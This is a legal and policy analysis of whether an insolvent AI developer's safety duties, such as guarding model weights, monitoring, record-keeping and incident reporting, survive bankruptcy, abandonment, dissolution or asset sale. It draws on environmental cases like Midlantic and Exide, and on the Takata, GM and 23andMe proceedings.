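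Apex Oil had the most expensive duty in this group, which was to clean up millions of gallons of oil from a predecessor's refinery under Hartford, Illinois. The oil was contaminating the groundwater and sending fumes into houses. Apex had gone through bankruptcy two decades earlier. It no longer refined oil and would have had to pay a contractor about $150 million for the cleanup. Apex argued that an order it could obey only by spending money was a debt, which the old bankruptcy had cancelled.

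Judge Posner (2009), in *United States of America v. Apex Oil Company, Inc*, rejected this argument. The statute behind the order let the government demand a clean-up but not money in its place, so the government had no right to payment, even though complying would cost Apex money. Nearly every court order costs the defendant something. Posner also saw no reason to treat paying a contractor differently from paying an employee, and he pointed out that doing so would discourage polluters from keeping the skills to clean up after themselves. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that dismissed its security team and then objected that it would have to hire one.

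Apex also objected that the order was vague, since it required "adequate" equipment and left much to the EPA's approval. Posner agreed that it was vague but upheld it because nobody could specify a 15-year project in advance. A court would have to tolerate similar vagueness in an order to keep model weights secure, since methods of attack change.

Courts do not all agree. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, cancelled a comparable duty in *United States v. Whizco* (1988). Posner thought nothing in that decision would stop bankruptcy from cancelling every order that costs money. Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal court in Manhattan later held that a government's right to a clean-up order was not a dischargeable claim, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Southern District of New York Says Environmental Injunctions are Not Claims*.

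The best policy argument against letting safety duties survive bankruptcy is that they can destroy the company that is supposed to carry them out. Apex said that if it had expected a $150 million bill, it would have liquidated and left the government to pay the whole cost. Posner replied that the government apparently thought it was better off, on balance, if clean-up duties survived. The argument may be stronger for an AI developer, because its ability to look after a model depends heavily on staff who would leave in a liquidation.

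A duty that survives bankruptcy is also of little use if the company does not. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in a separate opinion in *Kovacs* that a corporation usually dissolves after Chapter 7 and has no later earnings, so a state's only recovery may be a claim on what the company owned before bankruptcy. A regulator will therefore argue in a reorganisation that the duty is not a claim. In a liquidation, it may want the duty treated as a claim or, better still, an order that the estate pay for the work as it is done.

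### Enforcement and payment during the case

The police-power exception to the automatic stay, in section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code, lets a government sue a bankrupt company over health and safety and enforce the judgment, unless the judgment is for money. In *Kovacs*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted Ohio's pursuit of money with an earlier case, *Penn Terra*. There, Pennsylvania had asked only that a bankrupt company comply with environmental law, and the stay did not apply. A state with the necessary powers could therefore order a bankrupt developer to restore the access controls on its model's weights. It could also sue for a penalty and have a court set the amount, but it would have to wait with the other creditors to collect it.

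A separate federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires the trustee to run the estate's property according to the valid laws of the state where it is located, even if no regulator has sued. This is simple for a factory, which is in one state. But a developer may have copies of the same weights on servers in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa while its main safety duties come from California law. Creditors could argue that California law doesn't apply under the statute because the weights are not there. California would reply that the developer also does business in the state and that bankruptcy does not exempt it from the ordinary law there. Courts also disagree about whether the statute covers a Chapter 7 trustee who is only selling assets, not operating the business.

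The Code gives priority to "actual, necessary costs and expenses of preserving the estate". LTV and its unsecured creditors argued that the EPA was trying to get priority for an old debt by spending the money during the case. Newman disagreed. He relied on *Midlantic*, the Supreme Court's 1986 ruling on abandoning hazardous property, and reasoned that if the estate may not abandon a dangerous site, removing the danger is a necessary cost of holding it. Clean-up costs incurred during the case at sites LTV still owned therefore had priority as administrative expenses, although the court had to examine each item of spending.

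That ruling covered only property the debtor still owned. Torwico had to deal with a pit on someone else's land, but Stapleton did not decide whether the work would have priority over other debts. By analogy, an estate would have a clear duty to pay for guarding the weights on its own servers. A regulator could probably also order it to deal with a copy left on a former partner's machine, but would have more trouble getting that work paid for ahead of other debts.

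### What the ranking is worth

An invented example shows how much money depends on whether a safety duty survives or becomes a debt. A developer's assets sell for $400 million. It owes a secured lender $350 million, and the lawyers and other professionals in the case cost $20 million. Other unsecured creditors are owed $900 million. One year of safety work, covering all four duties, costs $6 million. For simplicity, the example leaves out taxes and unpaid wages.

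The lender takes its $350 million and the professionals take $20 million, which leaves $30 million. If the safety work is an administrative expense, the estate pays the full $6 million and divides the remaining $24 million among the unsecured creditors. If the work is an ordinary claim, the estate divides the $30 million among $906 million in unsecured claims, including the $6 million for safety work.

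| | Administrative expense | Ordinary claim |
|---|---|---|
| Left after the lender and professionals | $30 million | $30 million |
| Paid for safety work | $6 million (100%) | about $0.2 million (3.3%) |
| Paid to other unsecured creditors | $24 million (2.7%) | about $29.8 million (3.3%) |

If the work costs $6 million a year, $0.2 million pays for about 12 days of it. The money would probably also arrive months or years late, since unsecured creditors usually wait until the end of the case. A security contractor would not start work on those terms, so treating the duty as an ordinary claim means in practice that either nobody performs it or a government does and recovers almost nothing.

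Creditors have good reason to oppose giving the safety work priority. A supplier owed $1 million would receive about $26,700 with that priority and $33,100 without it. Many of these creditors had no part in creating the risk, and some may be small businesses or former customers. But the safety work's $6 million cost is only 1.5% of what the assets sold for, and the people whom a stolen model might harm had no chance to negotiate with the developer.

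Priority helps only if money remains after the lender is paid. Suppose the assets sell for $360 million instead. Only $10 million is left for $26 million of administrative expenses, and if each expense is paid at the same percentage, the safety work gets about $2.3 million. The estate can charge a lender for the reasonable cost of preserving its collateral, but only as far as the lender benefits. That could cover guarding weights the lender hopes to sell, but is unlikely to cover keeping an incident log. In Canada, the Supreme Court's 2019 *Redwater* decision on oil wells puts some environmental duties in a stronger position against lenders.

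### Car recalls and Takata

Congress has answered this question for the auto industry. Under 49 U.S.C. 30120A, a manufacturer's duty to recall and fix unsafe vehicles and parts survives bankruptcy. The section also treats the duty as a claim of the US government and gives it priority under 31 U.S.C. 3713, an older statute that puts the government first when someone who owes it money is insolvent. That statute does not normally apply in bankruptcy, but section 30120A makes an exception for recalls. The text does not make clear whether the claim ranks ahead of secured lenders or the costs of the bankruptcy case. Congress passed the section in 2012 for Chapter 11 and extended it to Chapter 7 in 2015.

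Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, put its American companies into Chapter 11 bankruptcy in June 2017, after some of its inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas, had ruptured and killed people. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Takata* (2018), a set of slides by lawyers and advisers, counts 24 deaths worldwide and more than 70 million inflators recalled by 19 carmakers. The carmakers filed claims of over $45 billion. Key Safety Systems bought most of the business for $1.59 billion without taking on the faulty inflators or the liability for them.

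The recalls continued, largely because the carmakers had their own duties and enough money to carry them out. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Questions Delays in Critical Takata Recall Repairs* (2016) reported that, months before Takata filed for bankruptcy, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had stressed that the carmakers were ultimately responsible for the cost of replacements. The carmakers absorbed much of that cost and became unsecured creditors for it, according to *Takata Files for Bankruptcy, Recall Repairs to Continue*.

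The carmakers also needed Takata to stay open, because it made many of the replacement parts. Carrier Management (2017) reported that they agreed to provide up to $400 million in support during the case in exchange for access to its plants. They would do this by paying Takata early and not deducting what it owed them. The operations that Key Safety Systems did not buy kept making inflators. Davis Polk's *Advice to Volkswagen on the global restructuring of Takata* describes a trust that took production lines to make replacement kits and limit the harm from the recalls.

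The parties negotiated all this, so it is hard to tell how much section 30120A contributed. The section may have discouraged anyone from proposing to drop the recalls. The police-power exception clearly affected the bargaining. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute slides, Takata worried most about lawsuits by Hawaii, New Mexico and the US Virgin Islands, which the stay might not stop.

People already injured by the inflators had ordinary claims for money. Carrier Management (2018) reported that a committee of injured drivers dropped its objection to the plan after 13 carmakers agreed to contribute about $80 million to $130 million. A criminal plea deal had created a separate fund of $125 million. Takata spent about $4.5 million on vehicle owners' names and addresses and mailed more than 80 million postcards to tell them about their rights. A developer whose weights had leaked could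 not compile such a list, because anyone might be a victim. A developer that sold its chatbot directly to the public would also have no equivalent of the carmakers, which had their own duty to repair the product.

Takata's records are a closer parallel. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 2015 imposed both penalties and duties to act, and a separate order that year required Takata to preserve recalled inflators and test data for the agency's investigation. As Takata left bankruptcy, NHTSA's *Amendment to the February 25, 2015 Preservation Order and Testing Control Plan* (2018) kept the preservation duties in force and accounted for a new company that would store the inflators. Takata had to keep all test data, video, photographs and related messages unaltered and give NHTSA any inflator the agency requested, but the share of returned inflators it had to store fell from 10% to 5%.

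Keeping even 5% of the inflators became a burden, and by July 2020 the company was storing about 2 million and adding 50,000 a month. NHTSA's *Second Amendment to the February 25, 2015 Preservation Order* replaced the percentage with a target of 1,025,800 inflators, chosen to represent each carmaker, inflator type and year of manufacture. The order also binds successors and covers the closure of the warehouse, which the company then expected in early 2023. Another organisation could take the inflators with NHTSA's approval, and the company would send the rest for disposal. The closure clause covers only the inflators and does not name anyone to take over the test data.

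For a failed AI developer, a similar order could specify which model versions and test results to keep, and what to do if nobody suitable would take them. NHTSA could negotiate its order with Takata because it had been investigating defects for years before the company failed. An AI regulator that first learned of a model's problems from the bankruptcy petition would be in a much weaker position to negotiate one.

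### Applying the tests to the four AI duties

Monitoring is the easiest duty to classify while the service is running. An estate that keeps selling access to a model is operating a business and has to obey the law, and the reviewers' wages are a cost of earning that revenue. Creditors can fairly reply that the estate could switch the service off, which would end the duty on its own servers because there would be no traffic to review. Their case is weaker if copies are still running on customers' machines and the developer is supposed to watch for misuse. Under Stapleton's reasoning, the duty might still cover those copies, although the estate would earn nothing by performing it.

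The creditors' best comparison for guarding the weights is the sealed drums. Encrypted weights on a locked server harm nobody today, and they become dangerous only if someone steals them, which may never happen. The company trained the model before it filed for bankruptcy, so guarding the weights looks like a cost left over from past business, which Baird and Jackson would call a debt. A regulator would answer that a drum can stay sealed for years without attention, while a file's protection weakens as soon as engineers stop patching servers and cancelling old logins. The regulator could also cite the *Kovacs* rule that whoever holds the property must obey the law.

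The regulator has the stronger argument. Under Newman's test, even the sealed drums produce a claim only if the government could have done the work itself and billed the company. California's SB 53 gives the state no such power over model weights, so there is no right to payment that the duty could turn into. If a legislature let a regulator do the work itself and recover its costs, the weights would be safer but this argument would be weaker. *Torwico* suggests that the regulator could avoid this problem by issuing its order under a provision that lets it require performance but not payment.

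The regulator must also get the estate to pay for custody of the model's weights. Creditors have little reason to object while a sale is likely. Once nobody will bid, the regulator needs Newman's argument about property too dangerous to abandon. To support it, the regulator would need evidence about the particular model, such as a test in which the model gave real help with making a biological weapon, because general worry about AI will probably not be enough. Whether the estate has to pay could therefore depend on the developer's own evaluation records.

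A duty to keep the record is harder to defend as a response to a hazard. Deleting a file of test results endangers nobody, and creditors would call the cost of keeping it ordinary paperwork. A regulator could reply, as NHTSA did about Takata's inflators, that it needs the evidence to decide whether present safety measures are adequate. That reply is persuasive while the model is in use or might be sold, but much less so once every copy is gone. Under Posner's reasoning, the duty could survive even without an active hazard, because nobody has a right to money in place of performance. Stapleton, however, relied on the waste still leaking. Storing the record costs so little that creditors may not contest it.

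If the developer missed an incident-reporting deadline before it filed for bankruptcy, the fine for lateness is a debt. The duty to report is not, because the fault behind the incident may still be hurting users and the regulator cannot act on an incident it doesn't know about. Torwico's pit was also an old wrong that came to light only after the bankruptcy filing. Creditors could argue that reporting on a model that is now offline prevents nothing, but this is less convincing if someone is about to buy the model and switch it on again. Whoever runs the service during the bankruptcy case must report any new incidents as part of operating lawfully.

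Safety promises in private contracts are the most likely to become debts. If a developer promised a business customer that it would monitor for misuse, the usual remedy for a breach is damages, which are a claim. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Non-Claim Status of Clean-Up Injunctions Limited to States* describes *Krafczek*, a 2007 decision in which a federal court in Pennsylvania declined to extend the protection in *Torwico* to private parties. OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general should be stronger than a customer's contract because a state would be asking for performance to protect the public.

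A civil penalty punishes a breach without replacing the duty, although creditors could argue that the penalty in SB 53 means that breaking the duty does give rise to a right to payment. New Jersey imposed a $22,500 penalty on Torwico in the same order that required the closure plan, and the duty to close the pit still survived. But New Jersey had the power to order the work. If California can seek only a penalty, it can win a judgment during the bankruptcy but cannot collect it outside the bankruptcy process, and it has no order to enforce against the trustee. Some courts rank penalties for a trustee's own violations as administrative expenses, which would give a trustee a reason to comply. Otherwise the state would need another law that lets it ask a court to order the weights secured.

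## Can a trustee abandon a model, or can it be left behind when the company is dissolved?

A US trustee can usually abandon a model that nobody will buy. The main exception comes from a 1986 Supreme Court decision about contaminated oil, and later courts have applied it only to imminent dangers. If the company then dissolves, neither Delaware nor English law makes anyone responsible for guarding the weights it leaves behind.

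### The power to abandon property

Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee, after notice and a hearing, abandon property that is a burden to the estate or has too little value to be worth keeping. A model's weights fit both descriptions if they cost money to guard and no one bids on them.

Abandoned property goes to someone with a right to possess it, according to a Senate report printed in the U.S. Code (2008). That is normally the bankrupt company, or sometimes a lender. After a Chapter 7 case the company has no staff or money, so it cannot look after any weights returned to it. If the company listed an asset in its court papers and the trustee did nothing with it, the asset returns to the company automatically when the case closes. An asset the company never listed, such as a forgotten backup disk, stays in the estate and could remain there indefinitely, even though nobody is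 running the estate any more.

The Bankruptcy Rules require a trustee who plans to abandon a model to notify the creditors and the U.S. trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. They then have 14 days to object. The rules don't require notice to a safety regulator to whom the company owes no money, so the regulator may hear about the abandonment too late to object.

### The oil at Quanta Resources

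Quanta Resources processed waste oil in Edgewater, New Jersey, and Long Island City, New York. In June 1981 New Jersey officials discovered that it had accepted more than 400,000 gallons of oil containing PCBs, which are highly toxic and cause cancer. Quanta filed for Chapter 11 in October, and New Jersey ordered a clean-up the next day. A month later the case became a liquidation. Investigators then found another 70,000 gallons in leaking containers at the New York site. The mortgages on that site exceeded its value, and the trustee could not sell it.

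The bankruptcy court let the trustee abandon the New York site and later the oil in New Jersey. When he left the New York site, he removed the 24-hour guard and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million decontaminating everything at the site except the soil underneath.

In *Midlantic* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the bankruptcy court should not have allowed the abandonment. Justice Powell wrote that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". Before allowing abandonment, a court must set conditions that adequately protect the public. Section 554 does not include this limit, but Powell inferred it from cases decided before 1978, when Congress first wrote the abandonment power into the Code. One court had refused to let a trustee leave barges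 blocking a shipping channel, and another had made a utility seal its underground steam lines before abandoning them.

Powell also noted that the trustee had not taken even minor precautions, such as fencing the sites or sealing the tanks, and had made an existing danger worse by withdrawing the guards who kept out intruders and vandals. But Powell called the exception narrow. It does not cover a "speculative or indeterminate future violation" of safety laws, and it applies only to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm".

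Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, replied that Congress had put explicit safety exceptions elsewhere in the Code and none in section 554. He thought the majority had misread a handful of old cases, and that the trustee need only warn the authorities, who could then guard the site. He would have made an exception only for an emergency that no one but the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite left on a furnace in a school basement. He also objected that forcing the estate to pay for a clean-up puts the state ahead of other creditors, which Congress had not authorised.

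Warning the authorities would work less well for a model than for oil. New York could send its own guards to an oil yard, but a regulator cannot secure a model's weights without the passwords, the encryption keys and a list of the copies, which only the company has. An unattended model may therefore come closer to Rehnquist's exception than the oil did.

### Exide's battery plant

Later courts have generally read *Midlantic* narrowly, according to the law firm Lane Powell's *Exide Bankruptcy Highlights Limitations on Environmental Exception for Abandonment*. These courts block abandonment only if it would both break a law that protects the public and cause imminent, identifiable harm. The test did not stop a plan to abandon one of California's most contaminated industrial sites.

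Exide Technologies was the last operator of a battery-recycling plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles. California's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) identified about 10,000 homes within 1.7 miles of the plant for lead testing (DTSC, 2026). In May 2020 Exide filed its third bankruptcy in two decades, this time to sell what it could and close.

Under Exide's plan, a new environmental trust would take over the Vernon site if DTSC promised not to sue the trustee. Otherwise Exide would abandon the site, no sooner than 30 October. In both cases DTSC could use about $26 million that Exide had set aside long before, plus $2.6 million from a settlement with Exide's creditors. DTSC argued that *Midlantic* required another $43 million.

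The bankruptcy judge approved the plan. He agreed that the lead was dangerous but found that abandoning the site would not create an imminent danger. The most contaminated building stood inside a tent-like enclosure, which contractors inspected daily. The site's engineer testified that the public would be safe even if nobody could get in for two weeks. DTSC objected that the enclosure had failed several times during the case. DTSC's *FAQs Exide Technologies, LLC Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) said that the court had let Exide "evade its obligations".

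In the end, Exide never abandoned the site. After a federal district judge refused to suspend the plan, DTSC signed the agreement, and the trust took over on 26 October 2020. The same judge later held in *In re Exide Holdings, Inc* (Andrews, 2021) that the abandonment question was moot, but he answered it in case a higher court disagreed. He upheld the plan because it provided money, a two-week handover and contractors who were ready to continue. In his view, DTSC's reading of *Midlantic* would make bankrupt companies remove every long-term risk before abandoning a site, which the case does not require.

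The long-term risk fell mostly on the public. The trust had expected its money to last until the end of 2022, but EPA's *Former Exide Vernon trust timeline* (2022) shows that from 1 May that year it did little more than own the property and pay its taxes and fees. California has dedicated $750 million since the bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LA County battery recycler on the verge of becoming California next Superfund* (2024). DTSC had counted 6,118 cleaned homes by March 2026. The site's addition to the federal Superfund list was still pending that May, according to CALÓ News (2026).

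A trustee could use the engineer's two-week estimate as a standard for model weights. If an engineer testified that the encrypted files would be safe for two weeks without attention, a Delaware court might well find no imminent danger. But Andrews relied on nearly $29 million and a workforce already on the site, and a bankrupt AI developer may have no such money or staff.

### What would count as an identified hazard?

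A regulator who wants to stop a trustee from abandoning a model has to name a law that abandonment would break. California's SB 53 is the obvious candidate. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. A court could reasonably treat these as identified hazards.

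It is harder to show that abandonment would violate SB 53, because the law lets each large developer decide in its own framework how to secure unreleased weights. If the developer promised there to protect the weights until deletion, leaving them on an unattended server would break that promise and therefore violate the statute. If the framework is vaguer, the regulator might have no violation to cite. New Jersey had a permit that prohibited the PCBs and an order to clean up the site. A general AI statute is probably specific enough to prevent abandonment only if it is backed by something similar, such as an order about a named model.

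The regulator must also show that the harm is imminent, and creditors will say that theft of the model is speculative. The regulator's best reply is that Powell counted the loss of the guards at Quanta's sites as a danger, even though that danger depended on the possibility of a break-in. But Quanta's containers were already leaking, so the regulator would need evidence of a comparable weakness in the model's protection.

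No court has decided a case like this. The table gives the likely result in some possible situations, assuming the regulator can name a law that abandonment would break.

| Situation when the trustee asks to abandon the model | Is there imminent, identifiable harm? |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, with every key destroyed | No, because nobody can run the model |
| Encrypted weights on an offline disk, with the keys locked up | Probably not |
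| Weights on a connected server that former staff can still enter; tests found real help with a biological weapon | Probably |
| The same server, but nobody ever tested the model for dangerous abilities | Hard to prove, even if the model is dangerous |
| Signs that an intruder is already in the network | Very probably, if the model is known to be dangerous |
| A chatbot still answering the public without monitoring, after repeated reports of harm | Very probably |

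### What happens to the files

The court's order changes who is legally responsible for the weights but leaves the files where they are. If they are in a rented cloud account, the bankrupt company is again the customer and will not pay the bill, so the host suspends the account and eventually deletes its contents. Deletion may be the best available outcome for a dangerous model with no buyer, but it is unreliable because a lender may keep paying in the hope of a later sale, and the host deletes only the copies it holds.

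Losing the encryption keys can have the same effect as deletion. Engineers sometimes destroy keys deliberately because it is quicker than erasing every disk. An accidental loss gives less assurance that the model is gone, since a former employee may have kept a key or an unencrypted copy may exist. The loss also means nobody can run the model again to check an old test result.

If the developer owned its machines, the disks may pass to a landlord clearing the building or a dealer in used servers, and whoever buys the servers may not know what is on them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

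Abandoning a model does not remove the copies held by customers, partners or former staff. While the developer was operating, it could track these copies and demand their return. After abandonment, nobody tracks them, and the weights probably lose trade secret protection, so a person who obtained a copy would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

The conditions that *Midlantic* lets a court impose could cost much less for a model than for a waste site. The court could require the trustee to list the known copies, cancel old logins, wipe the disks, destroy the keys and certify the result under oath. An engineer who knew the system might do most of this in a few days, so Rehnquist's objection about creditors' money would be weaker than it was against a $2.5 million clean-up. The estate would have to hire that engineer before the staff dispersed and save the evaluation record and incident log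 before wiping anything.

### The rules for a failed hospital

Congress has written a more detailed procedure for hospitals and other health-care businesses. It applies to patient records when the trustee cannot afford to store them as the law requires. States typically require storage for seven years, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code, set out in the U.S. Code's *Disposal of patient records* (2019), shortens this to about a year:

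1. The trustee publishes a newspaper notice that unclaimed records will be destroyed after 365 days. OpenJurist's *11 USC Appendix Rule 6011* adds that the notice must identify the facility, explain how to claim records and give the deadline, without naming any patient.
2. During the first 180 days, the trustee also tries to reach each patient and the relevant insurers by mail.
3. If records remain unclaimed after 365 days, the trustee writes by certified mail to each appropriate federal agency and asks it to take them. The agency may refuse.
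4. If no agency accepts, the trustee destroys the records. PolicyRisk's *Title 11, §351* explains that this means shredding or burning paper and making electronic records impossible to recover. The trustee then has 30 days to file a report certifying the destruction and describing the method.

Within 30 days of the filing, the court must also order the appointment of an ombudsman to represent patients and monitor the quality of their care, unless it finds this unnecessary, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 11, §333*. The ombudsman must have no stake in the case and reports to the court at least every 60 days, and immediately if care declines significantly.

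Section 503(b)(8) makes the necessary costs of closing a health care business an administrative expense, including the cost of disposing of records and moving patients elsewhere. Costs that a federal or state agency incurs get the same priority as the trustee's own, so the agency does not have to argue, as the EPA did against LTV, that its work preserved the estate.

None of this applies to an ordinary AI developer, but Congress could adapt it. The order of steps suits incident logs and evaluation records quite well, but the agency should not be free to refuse them, because investigators may need them years later. Destruction is a sensible last step for weights, but publicly inviting claims to them would be reckless unless a regulator vetted the claimants. A year is too long to leave weights in an estate that can't afford storage. An ombudsman with technical training could check whether anyone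 was still reading the logs, but would have to start much sooner than 30 days into the case.

### Dissolution in Delaware

A Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years after it dissolves, or longer if the Court of Chancery extends the period. During that time it can sue and be sued, settle its affairs and dispose of its property, but it cannot carry on its old business. As part of settling its affairs, it could delete a model's weights or hand them to a custodian, but it could not keep running a chatbot for the public. Its directors must also provide for claims likely to emerge within ten years, but only as far as its assets allow, and an insolvent developer will have nothing to set aside.

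A company that has been through Chapter 7 may never formally dissolve. It stops paying its annual state tax, and Delaware eventually voids its charter.

A regulator could still ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver for a dissolved company's remaining property, as state law allows anyone to do if they show good cause. In *Krafft-Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a receiver could act even after the three-year wind-up period if the company still had property. That case concerned asbestos claims against a dissolved company with unused insurance. Weights on a surviving disk might also count as property, but they would not cover the receiver's fees as insurance could.

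### Disclaimer and ownerless property in the UK

An English liquidator, who does much the same job as a Chapter 7 trustee, can disclaim "onerous property" under section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986. This includes unprofitable contracts and anything hard to sell or likely to require money or effort from the company. A model with no buyer would probably qualify, as would an expensive contract with a cloud host. The liquidator only has to give notice, without the hearing that US law requires. Disclaimer ends the company's rights and liabilities in the property, and anyone who suffers a loss as a result becomes a creditor for that amount.

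The leading case concerned waste-handling licences. Celtic Extraction ran a licensed landfill near Swansea. When it went into liquidation in 1998, it owed £232,975, and its only assets were £8,863 that others owed it, most of which was pledged to its bank. The Official Receiver, a government official acting as liquidator, wanted to disclaim the licence, which meant giving it up along with its duties. He sought to do the same for a chemical company whose site needed work costing up to £300,000.

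*Official Receiver v Environment Agency*, in Estates Gazette, reports that in 1999 the Court of Appeal let a liquidator disclaim a waste licence. Lord Justice Morritt held that a waste licence is property because the law entitles qualifying applicants to one, holders can transfer it and people pay for it. The Environment Agency relied on the principle that the polluter pays, but Morritt thought it did not extend to a polluter who cannot pay, since the cost would then fall on the other creditors. Only clear words in a statute could stop a liquidator from disclaiming a licence.

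Scotland's highest civil court took a different view when the Scottish Coal Company collapsed. Complying with environmental rules at the company's unsold open-cast mines cost around £478,000 a month, enough to consume its assets (Combe and Rudd, 2018, *Abandonment of land and the Scottish Coal case*). In 2013 the court reversed a lower court's decision to let the liquidators give up the land, holding that nobody in Scotland can "transfer land into oblivion". It also refused to let them disclaim the mines' water permits. Out-Law News (2013) pointed out that *Celtic Extraction* had concerned a different environmental regime.

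Scottish judges went further in the 2018 *Doonin* case, where a waste company had about £600,000 and faced clean-up notices that would cost £2.3 million to £3.7 million to obey. The court treated the clean-up as an expense of the liquidation, payable before ordinary debts but after the liquidators' fees. The same waste law applies in England, and *Lessons from Scotland* (Mamutse, 2020) asks whether English courts might eventually overrule *Celtic Extraction*.

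The Scottish rule about land would probably not apply to a model, because the lower court in *Scottish Coal* assumed that an owner can abandon movable goods, and a disk containing the weights is movable. The decision on permits is more relevant, but only to a developer that holds a permit with continuing safety duties.

Once a UK company dissolves, anything it still owns passes to the Crown as bona vacantia, or ownerless property. Government lawyers manage this property and can disclaim it. The Crown would get the company's disks and any copyright, though its lawyers might not know that the disks existed. English law does not generally treat information as property, so the Crown would have no clear right to recover copies of the model held by others.

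Money set aside for safety can also pass to the Crown. Estates Gazette reports a later case in which a fund was meant to pay for emergency work at a landfill while the site's licence was in force. The liquidator's disclaimer ended the licence, so the Environment Agency could no longer draw on the fund, and the money became ownerless property. A fund for AI weights would have to avoid depending on a licence that a liquidator could cancel.

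Parliament had already avoided most of these problems for coal. Under the Coal Industry Act 1994, as Morritt noted, a coal licence is not property in an insolvency, so a liquidator cannot disclaim it. The holder must provide security for its liabilities, and the coal regulator can apply to delay or cancel the company's dissolution. If the UK licensed AI developers on similar terms, a failed company could not dissolve until someone had dealt with its weights, and the security could pay an engineer to do it.

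## Can the model be sold without the duties attached to it?

If someone will pay for a model, the trustee will probably sell it under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code rather than abandon it. The court can free the buyer from most of the seller's debts and liability for past wrongs, but normally not from laws that apply to whoever owns or runs the model. The buyer does not take on duties that bind only the original developer unless it agrees to or the court makes that a condition of the sale.

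### From the first bid to the court order

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 and sold its business that July, including the DNA data of about 13 million customers. Companies selling their business in bankruptcy often begin with a "stalking horse", a bidder who signs a contract at a price that other bidders must beat. A stalking horse that is outbid usually receives a fee. Lenders like the arrangement because it sets a minimum price. Claims Journal (2025) reported that 23andMe's lenders would release another $25 million only if the court approved a stalking-horse bid by 7 May.

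Seven bidders took part in a three-day auction for 23andMe that opened at $52 million, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. The runner-up was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. The court allowed a final round, but Regeneron did not raise its bid, and Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale to TTAM on 27 June.

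Judges mostly leave the terms of these sales to the parties and look only for a good business reason. A judge who hears no objection is unlikely to ask who will monitor a model after the sale. An appeal rarely helps, because section 363(m) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* protects a good-faith buyer unless a court suspends the sale while the appeal is pending. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Judge Walsh refused California's request for a suspension because he thought its appeal was "likely to fail".

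A regulator that wants safety conditions should therefore ask for them before the bidding starts. 23andMe (2025) announced in April 2025 that every bidder had to guarantee it would comply with the company's privacy policies. It also asked bidders how they would use the customer data and what security they had. An AI developer could ask the same questions about its weights, and could refuse to let bidders copy them while preparing their offers.

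### What the order removes

Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee sell property free of other people's "interests" in it if any one of five conditions applies. Two of these are that the holder of the interest consents and that a court could make the holder accept money instead. The Code doesn't define "interest", and courts have extended the word well beyond mortgages and liens. In the 23andMe bankruptcy, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors’ Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025) protects the buyer from product liability, environmental and privacy claims that arose from the seller's business.

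General Motors tested the limits of this protection. It filed for Chapter 11 on 1 June 2009, and 40 days later it sold its main business to "New GM", a company owned mostly by the US Treasury. The judge heard more than 850 objections in three days, according to *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. New GM agreed to take on 15 categories of liability, including accidents after the sale and repairs under warranty. During the hearing, state attorneys general negotiated one more, for claims under "lemon laws", which protect buyers of cars that dealers cannot fix.

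In February 2014 New GM began recalling cars whose ignition could turn off while the car was moving, which disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. Old GM had built many of them. Owners sued New GM, which replied that the sale order barred their claims, including claims for an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion in economic losses.

The Second Circuit held that a sale order can protect a buyer from a claim only if the claim flows from the seller's ownership of the assets, arises from what the seller did before the bankruptcy, and is made by someone who had some contact with the seller. People injured before the sale met this test, as did owners whose cars had lost value. People who bought Old GM cars second-hand after the sale did not meet it, because nobody could have identified them in 2009. The order also did not protect New GM from claims over its own wrongdoing, such as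 misleading drivers about the safety of the older cars.

New GM lost even on the ignition-switch claims that the order did cover. Old GM knew or should have known about the defect before the sale, and federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first owners. Yet Old GM told those owners about the sale only through newspaper notices. The court refused to enforce the order against them because they had no fair chance to object. General Motors (2017) petitioned the Supreme Court, complaining that the ruling made an innocent buyer pay for the seller's failure to give notice, but the Court declined to hear the case.

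This gives the buyer of an AI model a selfish reason to read the incident log and evaluation record before paying. If the developer knew that its chatbot had repeatedly encouraged self-harm and hid this from the court, the affected users might be able to sue the buyer despite the sale order. They would still have to show that state law makes the buyer liable for the seller's conduct.

The ruling also matters for regulators because the court limited free-and-clear sales to claims, and most courts have held that a duty to stop an ongoing hazard is not a claim. A sale order should not cancel such a duty, but the duty's survival does not by itself transfer it to the buyer. In the 23andMe case, the sale order preserved state and federal regulators' power to enforce the law against the new owner, TTAM, for its conduct after the sale. TTAM did not take on liability for 23andMe's earlier violations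 of state law. The table applies these rules to an AI model.

| Obligation | Likely position after a free-and-clear sale |
|---|---|
| Compensation for a user harmed before the sale | The user can claim only from the seller's estate, provided the seller gave proper notice |
| A fine because the seller failed to report an incident | Stays with the seller |
| A legal duty on whoever offers the model to the public | Binds the buyer if it offers the model |
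| A legal duty only on whoever trained the model | Stays with the seller |
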